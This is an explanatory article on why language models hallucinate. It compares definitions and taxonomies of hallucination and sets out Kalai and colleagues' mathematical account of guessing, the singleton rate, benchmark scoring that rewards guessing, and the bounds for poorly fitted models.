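# Why language models make errors that look like failures to generalise, and how model inaccuracy differs from other hallucinations

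## What counts as a hallucination, a factual error and a generalisation failure

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all run on such models. Their prose is fluent, but it sometimes includes false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. Researchers and journalists usually call these statements hallucinations. The word covers errors that have little else in common, such as an invented court case, a wrong birthday, a wrong count of the letters in a word, and a summary that says the opposite of the original article.

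Some of these mistakes look like failures to generalise, because the model follows a rule on familiar cases but breaks it on a new one. Others cannot be failures to generalise, because there was no rule to follow. Knowing roughly how a model arrives at an answer helps to tell them apart.

### Training and answering

Software splits text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, and a language model works on these tokens rather than on individual letters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which may reach a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce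 different answers.

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the numbers inside it so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Where language is regular, as in spelling and grammar, a model that predicts well is also mostly right. In post-training, the developer trains the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds usefully to a question instead of continuing it. Some developers also train the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it a reasoning model.

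A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to its answers match how often they are right. Similarly, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she puts the chance of rain at 70%. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and they note that post-training may make a model less well calibrated.

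A well-calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. Suppose it assigns equal probability to each of the 365 possible birthdays of a stranger. If the software then picks a date, the text will read "3 July", with no indication that the date had only a one-in-365 chance of being right. The model can avoid this error by abstaining, which means declining to answer or writing "I don't know", but only if training has made those tokens probable enough.

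Here, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood stated without any sign of doubt. Factual error is a broader term for any statement that is wrong about the world. If someone's birthday is in October, "It might be 3 July, but I'm not sure" is a factual error but not a hallucination, because it expresses doubt. Many authors define hallucination differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that only 35% of the recent papers they audited define it as a confident or plausible error.

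### Sorting errors by what they contradict

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation research, where it meant a translation disconnected from the original sentence. Researchers working on automatic summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the source article did not support. Their work led to the distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from it.

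*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) illustrates intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations with summaries of an article reporting that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the FDA rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the article. A summary adding that China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic hallucination because the article doesn't mention this. Ariana Martino, a data scientist, told Communications of the ACM that extrinsic hallucinations can be true, which matters a good deal for a company that wants answers from its own documents.

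Chatbots made the scheme awkward, because most questions to a chatbot come with no source at all. Many authors therefore moved to a split between factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination conflicts with the world. Liu and colleagues offer the answer that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which in fact went to Jon Fosse. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied, and that includes the instruction: in one of Cossio's examples the user asks for a translation of a question into Spanish, and the model answers the question in English. (It is a little odd to call that a hallucination, and on the definition above it isn't one, since the answer may contain nothing false.)

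Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to the newer scheme in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They argue that "factuality hallucination" conflates agreement with the world and agreement with the material the model had access to. They reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treat correctness about the world, which they call factuality, as a separate problem. In principle, only factuality has to be judged against an authority outside the model.

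Suppose that in December 2024 someone asks a model whose training data end in September 2023 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it answers Tokyo, in 2021, it is wrong, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024. Bang and colleagues do not count this error as a hallucination, because the answer is consistent with the model's training data. They would count "Cape Town" as an extrinsic hallucination, since the Summer Games have never taken place there. If the model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though it is factually correct.

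The meaning of "extrinsic" has changed. Researchers studying summaries defined it relative to the article, whereas Bang and colleagues define it relative to the training data, for claims that the input neither supports nor refutes.

The separation matters in practice because a model that abstains more often hallucinates less without having learned anything, whereas fresh documents can improve factuality. It also shapes the benchmark. Two of the new tests draw on Wikipedia, because most advanced models are assumed to have trained on it, and a third asks about things that do not exist, to see whether the model declines to answer. In one illustration, a model praises the unusual collection of novels at Storyhouse, an invented Hong Kong bookstore. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), by other researchers, adopts the separation and uses all three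 tests.

The weak spot is the assumption about Wikipedia. People outside the companies rarely see the full training data, so judging a model against that data is partly guesswork. Bang and colleagues also do not call a claim a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so their definition excludes a popular myth that a model has absorbed from the web, while the definition above includes it. Kalai and colleagues observe that the two definitions agree as long as the training data contain no errors, because the data could not then support a false claim. The definitions differ once the text is wrong or, as with Tokyo, out of date.

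Liu and colleagues try to reconcile these definitions. They argue that every definition implicitly assumes a reference world, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. In their test case, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who studies general question answering would not. Making the reference world explicit resolves most of this disagreement.

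None of these schemes explains why the model went wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten tries it answered 2 or 3. They present this as an intrinsic hallucination because the answer contradicts the word in the prompt. The summary with the rejected Ebola vaccine is also intrinsic. But the miscount plausibly happens because the model receives letters only in groups, which has no obvious bearing on a summary that reverses a news story, so fixing one error might not fix the other.

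Finer categories of hallucination don't necessarily identify the cause of an error. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides factuality and faithfulness hallucinations into 11 subtypes. One is called a "factual recall error", but the label describes only how the sentence looks. The paper's example is an answer that lists TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words, among pretrained language models. That sentence alone doesn't show whether the model had never learned what TF-IDF is, or had learned it and made a mistake anyway. Xu and colleagues also made their roughly 90,000 training examples by having GPT-4o alter correct answers to fit each definition, so a "recall error" in that collection need not involve any failure of recall.

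Bang and colleagues list missing knowledge, contradictory or noisy data, and modelling errors as causes, but they keep these separate from their two types. A modelling error can lead to either type. HALoGEN, another benchmark that Liu and colleagues review, comes closer to sorting by cause because it separates errors by whether the wrong fact was in the pretraining text.

### Sorting errors by cause

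An *arbitrary-fact error* is a wrong guess at a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, that no pattern in the data would reveal. *Model inaccuracy* is an error the model makes even though the training data were enough to determine the right answer, because it cannot represent the pattern or has fitted it badly. An *access error* is a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly when the wording or sampling is different. Kim and colleagues call this a semantic illusion. A *copied error* is a falsehood that the model repeats from its training text, which Kalai and colleagues classify as "garbage in, garbage out". A *source-conflict error* is an output that contradicts the prompt or a supplied document. Researchers call it an intrinsic or a faithfulness hallucination, with the small differences already described.

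| Kind of error | Question or task | Wrong answer | Why it belongs here | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary-fact error | Adam Kalai's birthday, as day and month | 03-07 (the true date is in autumn) | Other people's birthdays give no clue to his | Kalai and colleagues |
| Model inaccuracy | Number of Ds in DEEPSEEK | 2 or 3 (the right count is 1) | Spelling and counting follow rules that the data display | Kalai and colleagues |
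| Access error | How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark? | Two (it was Noah's ark) | The same respondent can say who built the ark | Kim and colleagues |
| Copied error | Is the Great Wall of China visible from space? | Yes | The claim is an old and popular myth | Cossio |
| Source-conflict error | Summarise an article in which a company missed analysts' expectations | The company exceeded expectations | The article states the opposite | Liu and colleagues |

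Some of these rows illustrate a kind of error more than they diagnose one. The question about Moses comes from experiments on people, who readily answer "two" although they know the story. Kim and colleagues borrow it to explain their term. To establish an access error in a model, one has to rephrase the question and check whether the model then answers correctly. Cossio lists the Great Wall myth simply as a factual error. A model that repeats the myth probably learned it from its training text, but confirming this would require checking that text.

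The source-conflict error also differs from the other categories in that its name describes a clash between texts, not a cause. It is a separate category because the information was in front of the model, which makes a gap in the training data a poor explanation. It overlaps with model inaccuracy. A miscount of the letters in DEEPSEEK, for example, also conflicts with the prompt, but it belongs under model inaccuracy because there is a fairly specific account of what is wrong in the model.

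### Model inaccuracy and generalisation failure

"Model inaccuracy" has no agreed technical meaning, and the narrow sense in the table is only one way to use the term. Some writers apply it to every wrong output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes hallucinations as "incorrect or inaccurate statements" made in a highly confident tone, which makes inaccuracy and hallucination nearly the same thing. Liu and colleagues define all hallucination as inaccurate modelling of the world that shows in the output. Under their definition, a wrong birthday is also an inaccuracy, so the term no longer distinguishes a badly learned pattern from a fact the model had no way to learn.

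The nearest formal category is what Kalai and colleagues call "poor models", where either no model of the given type can represent the concept or the particular model fits it badly. A figure in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their work published in *Nature*, compares three cases: spelling has a pattern that the model captures, letter counts have a pattern that the model captures poorly, and birthdays have no pattern. Model inaccuracy in the narrow sense is the letter-count case.

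A generalisation failure is the visible result of an inaccuracy in the learned model. The model gives right answers on cases like those in training but wrong answers on new cases that the same rule covers. For example, a model trained on sentences such as "There are 2 Ds in LADDER" might get the count right for every word in its training data without having learned to count. Nobody would notice the flaw until someone tried a word from outside that data. Overfitting, which Communications of the ACM lists among the causes of hallucination, is the standard example. The model follows its training data too closely and fails on new data.

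Inaccuracy and generalisation failure can occur separately. A model too simple to capture a pattern may get even its own training examples wrong. This is inaccuracy without a generalisation failure, because the model had not learned the pattern on those examples and so had no success to extend to new ones. A model may also extend the wrong rule when its training examples fit two rules equally well. It then fails on new cases, but the error falls outside the narrow sense of inaccuracy because the data had not determined the right answer.

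A wrong birthday is a factual error rather than a failure to generalise, because no rule connects one person's birthday to another's. A model that gets ten thousand birthdays right is no better able to work out the next one.

Kalai and colleagues also treat distribution shift as a separate category, meaning questions that differ substantially from the training text. They suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may trip some models for this reason. They think distribution shift could also contribute to the miscounted Ds, but that the poor model may be the greater factor, because reasoning models count the letters correctly. It can be hard to tell from a wrong answer alone whether the cause was an unusual question or a badly learned rule.

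### The dispute over the word

Mike Caulfield, who is known for SIFT, a method for checking claims online, writes that "the term hallucination has become nearly worthless in the LLM [large language model] discourse". The programmer Simon Willison quotes him with approval in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate* (2025). Caulfield says the term first described something quite strange, claims that matched no known source and could not be inferred from one. People then began to apply it to any error or imperfect summary. His example is a Google search tool that usually handled misinformation about a photograph correctly but occasionally repeated it as true. He argues that the wrong answers accurately summarised web pages that were themselves wrong.

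Willison ran into the same problem in December 2024, when he reported that Google's search summary gave a release date for a nonexistent sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, based on a fan-written wiki of imaginary films. He called it a hallucination, and readers objected that the model had done its job of summarising the pages it received. Willison accepted this about the model but maintained that the system around it was still giving people false information. The model did not hallucinate under the HalluLens definition, because its output agreed with its input, but it did under the definition of a hallucination as a plausible falsehood without any sign of doubt. The mistake was not a source-conflict error, and it was not quite a copied error either, because the falsehood came from a page the system had just fetched and not from the training text.

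Others object to the word "hallucination" because of what it implies. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* calls it misleading and potentially damaging. A popular replacement is "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive, and several readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argue for it. But this word, too, is already used in different ways. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for answers that are arbitrary or that contradict one another from one sample to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for an error that persists under every rewording they try. A model that gives the same wrong date however the question is phrased confabulates in Kim's sense, but shows none of the inconsistency described by the first definition.

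Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposes the term "shameless guesses". *Worth Reading* (2026), a short blog post about his article, reports his argument that models guess because training rewards correct answers and does not penalise incorrect ones. Unlike the other candidates, this term names a cause. It fits the invented birthday very well but fits the Great Wall myth badly, since a model trained on many repetitions of the myth does not need to guess.

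## The view that models guess where facts are missing

Kalai and colleagues make the mathematical case for the guessing account. They argue that pretraining produces a model that guesses wherever its training text left out a fact, and that developers then grade models in a way that rewards guessing. The *Nature* version of April 2026 has the same theorems as the September 2025 preprint, numbered differently. It drops the separate treatment of distribution shift and of problems too hard to compute, and adds an experiment on four commercial models. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

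The *Nature* version opens with a typical case. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

A model can't know what its training text left out, but this alone doesn't force it to produce falsehoods. A model would make no errors if it answered every question with "I don't know", or if it only recited sentences from an error-free training set. But either model would do badly at the task of pretraining, which is to match the training text as a whole, with all its variety. A model that perfectly matched the source of that text would also make no errors, but it would need an unrealistic amount of text to get there. The theory is about the models in between, which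 fit a large but finite body of text well. It assumes that the text contains no falsehoods, so any errors it predicts are in addition to errors copied from the training text.

### From writing text to judging it

The argument uses a language model as a classifier. Any language model assigns a probability to a given text, so one can accept texts with a high probability and reject the rest. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also make many when it generates text.

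This can be stated exactly for a finite set of plausible texts, split into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. These sets contain |V| and |E| texts. The training text has distribution p, and the model has its own distribution, p̂. The training text is error-free, so p puts no probability on E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ puts on E, which is the chance that a text the model writes is an error.

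Kalai and colleagues call the judging task Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The share of examples it gets wrong is err_iiv. The main bound is then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts the judge accepts, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model writes accepted texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

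The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, but the judge accepted it because the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. So for mistakes of this kind, the model's error rate is at least twice the judge's.

Now suppose the judge rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution. These texts are 15% of the judging task, since only half the task comes from that distribution. A calibrated model must also write rejected texts about 30% of the time. Only a small part of that 30% can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and the model writes each rejected text with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so rejected texts that are valid make up at most |V|/|E| of its output. The rest of the 30% must be errors.

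A single birthday illustrates the bound. Suppose one date is correct and the other 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the correct one, and gets half of its examples wrong. Because the judge accepts nothing, δ is 0, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 0.997. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 0.997.

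However, the bound drops to 0 for a model that always answers "3 July" when the true date is in October, because its δ is 1, even though the model is wrong every time. The theorem sets a minimum error rate for calibrated guessers, but it doesn't explain confident, fixed mistakes, which are much of what people complain about in chatbots.

A second version of the theorem adds prompts and replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For a true-or-false question, this ratio is at least 1, which makes the bound useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

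### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. The loss is high when the model gives that text a low probability.

Suppose that accepted texts make up 70% of the training distribution but the model writes them only 60% of the time, so that δ = 0.1. Multiply the probability of every accepted text by a number s, and rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the loss is now

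−p(T)·log s + log(1 − p̂(T) + s·p̂(T))

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), here −0.1. Because the slope is negative, increasing s slightly would lower the loss, so an easy improvement is still available. Once training has made all improvements of this kind, the slope and δ are both zero. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which is a mild assumption for a large network.

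Kalai and colleagues point out that this is a weak form of calibration, because it compares the model with the training text at a single threshold. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability satisfies it perfectly without having learned anything.

Because the theorem's bound depends on δ, a badly calibrated model can avoid errors. Suppose the training text answers a question 80% of the time and leaves it open 20% of the time. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it abstains 100% of the time instead of 20%, so it is badly calibrated, with a δ of 0.8. Kalai and colleagues also describe an error-free program that answers from a database and a calculator and abstains on everything else. For this reason they reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable for every system. The bound applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. In *Nature*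 they add that a model with good post-training *should* be poorly calibrated in this sense.

The theorem is about base models, which users rarely talk to. It can explain where the guessing comes from, but a different argument is needed to explain why models still guess after post-training.

### Facts that appear only once

The main bound is informative only if we know how often the judge is wrong. This is easy to work out for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays.

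The theory represents such facts with the arbitrary-facts model. Each question has a set of possible answers, and the correct one is picked uniformly at random, independently of other questions. Responses in the training text are either the correct answer or an abstention, which also counts as valid.

The theorem for this model relies on the *singleton rate*, sr, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the singleton rate estimates how often a question will come up that was never answered in the training data.

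For any learning method, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The step from unseen questions to errors uses a neat trick, which Kalai and colleagues set out in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. If the training data never gave someone's birthday, the trained model can't depend on it. One may therefore imagine that chance picks the true date only after training is over. Whatever the judge accepts or rejects, it will then do no better on that question than a coin toss. The judge's error rate on unanswered questions is a half, the main bound doubles it, and the result is roughly the share of unanswered questions.

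Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.20, each question has 364 wrong dates, N is 10^8 and δ is 0. The correction for the number of wrong dates is 2/364, or 0.0055. The correction for sample size is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. Subtracting both from 0.20 leaves 0.180, so the model would get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong if people ask about birthdays as often as the training text mentions them.

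The theorem also has an upper bound, which is close to the lower one. A simple calibrated learner memorises every answer in the training data and guesses evenly among the possible dates for everyone else. With the same numbers, its error rate is at most 0.201. So for large N, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is nearly equal to the singleton rate. The lower bound weakens quickly for smaller samples. It falls to about 0.08 at N = 10^6 and gives no guarantee at N = 10^4.

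Putting more "I don't know" into the training text doesn't solve the problem, and the theorem already allows for abstentions in the text. The calibrated learner abstains on each question as often as the training text does. But the people who wrote the text abstained when *they* didn't know the answer, so their abstentions don't show which facts the model is missing. Someone who writes about a person's birthday, for example, usually knows it.

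The results fit some familiar observations. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday or national capitals wrong, since the training text repeats these facts many times. They make more mistakes about a date of death that appears in one obituary, or a decision recorded only in the minutes of a town meeting.

But few real facts are as patternless as the theorem assumes. A person's name is some evidence of when and where they were born, and a model that uses such evidence will guess more accurately than chance. The minimum error rate for such facts would be lower than the singleton rate, by an amount the theorem doesn't give.

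Invented references are harder for this view to explain. Authors publicise their work, so a real article usually appears in several places, such as journal pages, CVs and other papers' bibliographies. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. It doesn't contradict a lower bound, because a model can make more errors than the minimum, but it means that missing facts can't be the main explanation. They suggest that a neural network represents a list of titles less well than a database filled from the same text would. If so, invented references are partly a result of model inaccuracy.

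The bound also concerns only how often a model errs, not which wrong answer it gives. Any other wrong date for Adam Kalai's birthday would have counted the same as the one DeepSeek-V3 gave, whether it was off by one day or six months. Similarly, a long biography counts as one error whether it contains one false detail or twenty.

### Testing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They call the singleton rate the monofact rate. They worked from an earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala (2024), which does not include prompts or abstentions. Under that bound, the hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration, apart from small corrections.

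The simplest models Miao and Kearns tested were bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. The training data were facts about films, each a list of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns controlled the monofact rate by repeating some facts many times and others rarely. They trained each model on 10,000 facts and had it generate 10,000 statements. The share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50% as the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%.

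The direction is what we would expect from the theory. The slope is half what it would be for a perfectly calibrated model, but these models also became less calibrated as the monofact rate rose, which the bound allows for. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model and the data. They treat the bound as a qualitative guide and don't claim to have confirmed the exact formula.

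A bigram model picks the year from the genre alone, so it can give the wrong year for a film even when the right year was in its training data. Some of the falsehoods in this experiment must therefore be model inaccuracies in the sense used here, and the rate of false statements doesn't separate them from guesses about missing facts. Trigram models, which look back two items, gave qualitatively the same results, and models that looked back further memorised better and hallucinated less.

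Miao and Kearns then trained four somewhat larger models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven attributes such as birth date, college and employer. Lower monofact rates again went with fewer hallucinations. In another experiment, they kept the monofact rate at about 28% and deliberately miscalibrated the smallest T5 model by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. The model became overconfident about those biographies, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

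The theory allows this trade-off, since a model can make fewer errors than its singleton rate if it gives up calibration. The theory gives only a lower bound on errors, so it doesn't predict that the model will make fewer. Miao and Kearns think the model wrote more of what it had learned well and less about facts it had barely seen. However, the altered model levelled off at prompted questions, such as completing "[Name]'s birthday is", while a model without the repetition kept improving.

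The result did not hold for either GPT-2 model. In both, the same late repetition made hallucination worse, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages did not help any of the models. Miao and Kearns suggest that architecture explains the difference, and they warn that a model may start to produce the repeated facts unprompted. They leave open whether repetition would harm a model's grasp of rules, such as those used in arithmetic or letter counting.

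Kalai and colleagues write that the study "largely corroborates" their theory. The study is reasonable support for the direction of the effect in small models with tidy facts. The two reviewers named in the published version, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, are evidently Kalai and Vempala, so the review was not independent of the theory. Neither team measured the singleton rate of the text used to train a commercial model, so their work can't show how much of ChatGPT's error rate the theory explains.

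### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach even a small model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that recognising when to abstain can be easier than answering correctly. For example, a small model that can't process Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one that can process some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. They argue that models still guess because developers compare them on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

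Under that rule, an answer with probability q of being right earns q points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever q is above zero, even if the question is a stranger's birthday and q is 1/365. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on almost any long test and look like the better model.

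The effect appears in two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the *Nature* paper's run, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the questions it didn't answer correctly. With one point added for each correct answer and one deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56.

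Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from mid-2025, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair answer with hallucinations scores 5 or 6 and an answer that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, so even there "I don't know" may score lower than an invented answer. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a few dedicated hallucination tests won't change much while the main benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining.

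The argument about scores is hard to dispute. The claim that these scores influence models is less certain, because it depends on how strongly developers optimise for them, which the paper argues for but doesn't measure. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-5-mini even though it often abstains and scores lower on SimpleQA as a result.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The remedy is to make errors cost something. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L. An answer with probability q of being right then earns q − (1 − q)L on average. This is above zero exactly when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

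L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which the *Nature* version corrects.) Giving t points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive, because guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds t.

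Exams have long used penalties of this kind, including India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, as exam instructions do, and that existing benchmarks should adopt the practice. Without a stated penalty, guessing and abstaining can each be right for some purpose, so no score is fair both to a model that tends to guess and to one that tends to abstain. When the scoring is stated, the same model can guess if errors carry no penalty and abstain if the penalty is high. The preprint calls the stated threshold a *confidence target*. The *Nature* version calls a question with stated scoring an *open rubric* and one without it a *closed rubric*.

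The *Nature* version adds an experiment to test which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In this deliberately simple method, the model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried it on SimpleQA with four models. The table gives the average score per question, first without the consistency check and then with it.

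| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

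The check lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy, which is the column for a closed rubric without a penalty. With open rubrics, it raises every model's score at every penalty in the study. Stating the penalty also helped on its own. Without any check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question included the warning that an error would lose a point.

The no-penalty result for open rubrics is less impressive than it looks, because Kalai and colleagues changed the method for that condition. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalised, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The check stops losing points there because it no longer abstains. Under a closed rubric, a penalty of 1 already favours the check, so the choice of whether to use it depends mostly on the penalty.

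The effect of open rubrics is clearer for the two small OpenAI models. When told to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and reached 21.8% accuracy, ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%. It had scored lower under the closed rubric because it abstained more, not because it knew less. Its error rate also rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, so a single instruction can greatly change a model's hallucination rate.

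All four of the larger models abstained too little when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. Kalai and colleagues report that the models responded to the instructions by abstaining more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher.

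These results come from prompting finished models, so they don't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on open-rubric tests, which is the recommended change. Kalai and colleagues also concede that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, since people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers.

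## The view that the model has learned the pattern badly

The guessing account explains why DeepSeek-V3 got Adam Kalai's birthday wrong, but not why it miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, since it wasn't missing any facts in that case. The obvious alternative explanation is that the model has learned the pattern badly.

A model can learn a pattern badly in at least three ways. Some types of model can't represent the pattern, however much text developers train them on. Others could represent it, but training leaves them with a cruder approximation. And a model may apply the right rule so weakly that a more common answer outweighs the correct one. Kalai and colleagues group the first two under "poor models", while the third comes from a separate line of research. A perfectly fitted model wouldn't favour a common wrong answer, so the third is arguably a case of the second. It deserves separate treatment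 because it helps predict which wrong answer the model will give.

### When a type of model cannot represent the pattern

Suppose the valid statements are points inside a circle, the errors are points outside it, and a learning program can separate them only with a straight line. Wherever the program draws the line, some points end up on the wrong side. More data would not help, because the program would still be limited to a straight line.

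Kalai and colleagues measure this kind of limit with opt(G), the lowest error rate that any classifier in a family G can achieve. As in the Is-It-Valid task, each classifier is built from a language model and accepts a response if the model gives that response a probability above some threshold t. G contains the classifiers for every t and every possible setting of the numbers inside a given kind of network.

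The judge built from any one model belongs to G, so its error rate, err_iiv, can't be lower than opt(G). Substituting opt(G) into the main bound gives the bound for poor models:

err ≥ 2·opt(G) − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

Here |V_c| and |E_c| are the numbers of valid and wrong responses to a question c, and δ again measures miscalibration. Suppose the best judge in the family misclassifies 20% of statements about letter counts. If each question has two valid responses (the right number and "I don't know") and at least 20 plausible wrong ones, a calibrated model of this kind must get at least 2 × 0.20 − 2/20, or 30%, of its answers wrong.

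A developer can lower the singleton rate by adding training text that repeats rare facts, but this wouldn't change opt(G), which depends on the type of model and the task, not on which examples are in the training text. To get below this limit, the developer has to change the model or the way it produces answers.

The bound based on opt(G) doesn't account for bad fit. If some setting of a network's parameters would count letters perfectly, opt(G) is zero, even if training produced a different setting that counts badly. For that model, one has to use the main bound with the model's own err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues also don't estimate opt(G) for any modern network, so the formula describes a source of error but doesn't predict how many errors ChatGPT will make.

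### A model that sees two words back

The bound has a cleaner version for multiple-choice questions. It assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer and that the model can't abstain. If C is the smallest number of choices on any question, then

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt(G)

With two choices, the error rate is at least opt(G). With four, it is at least 1.5 times opt(G).

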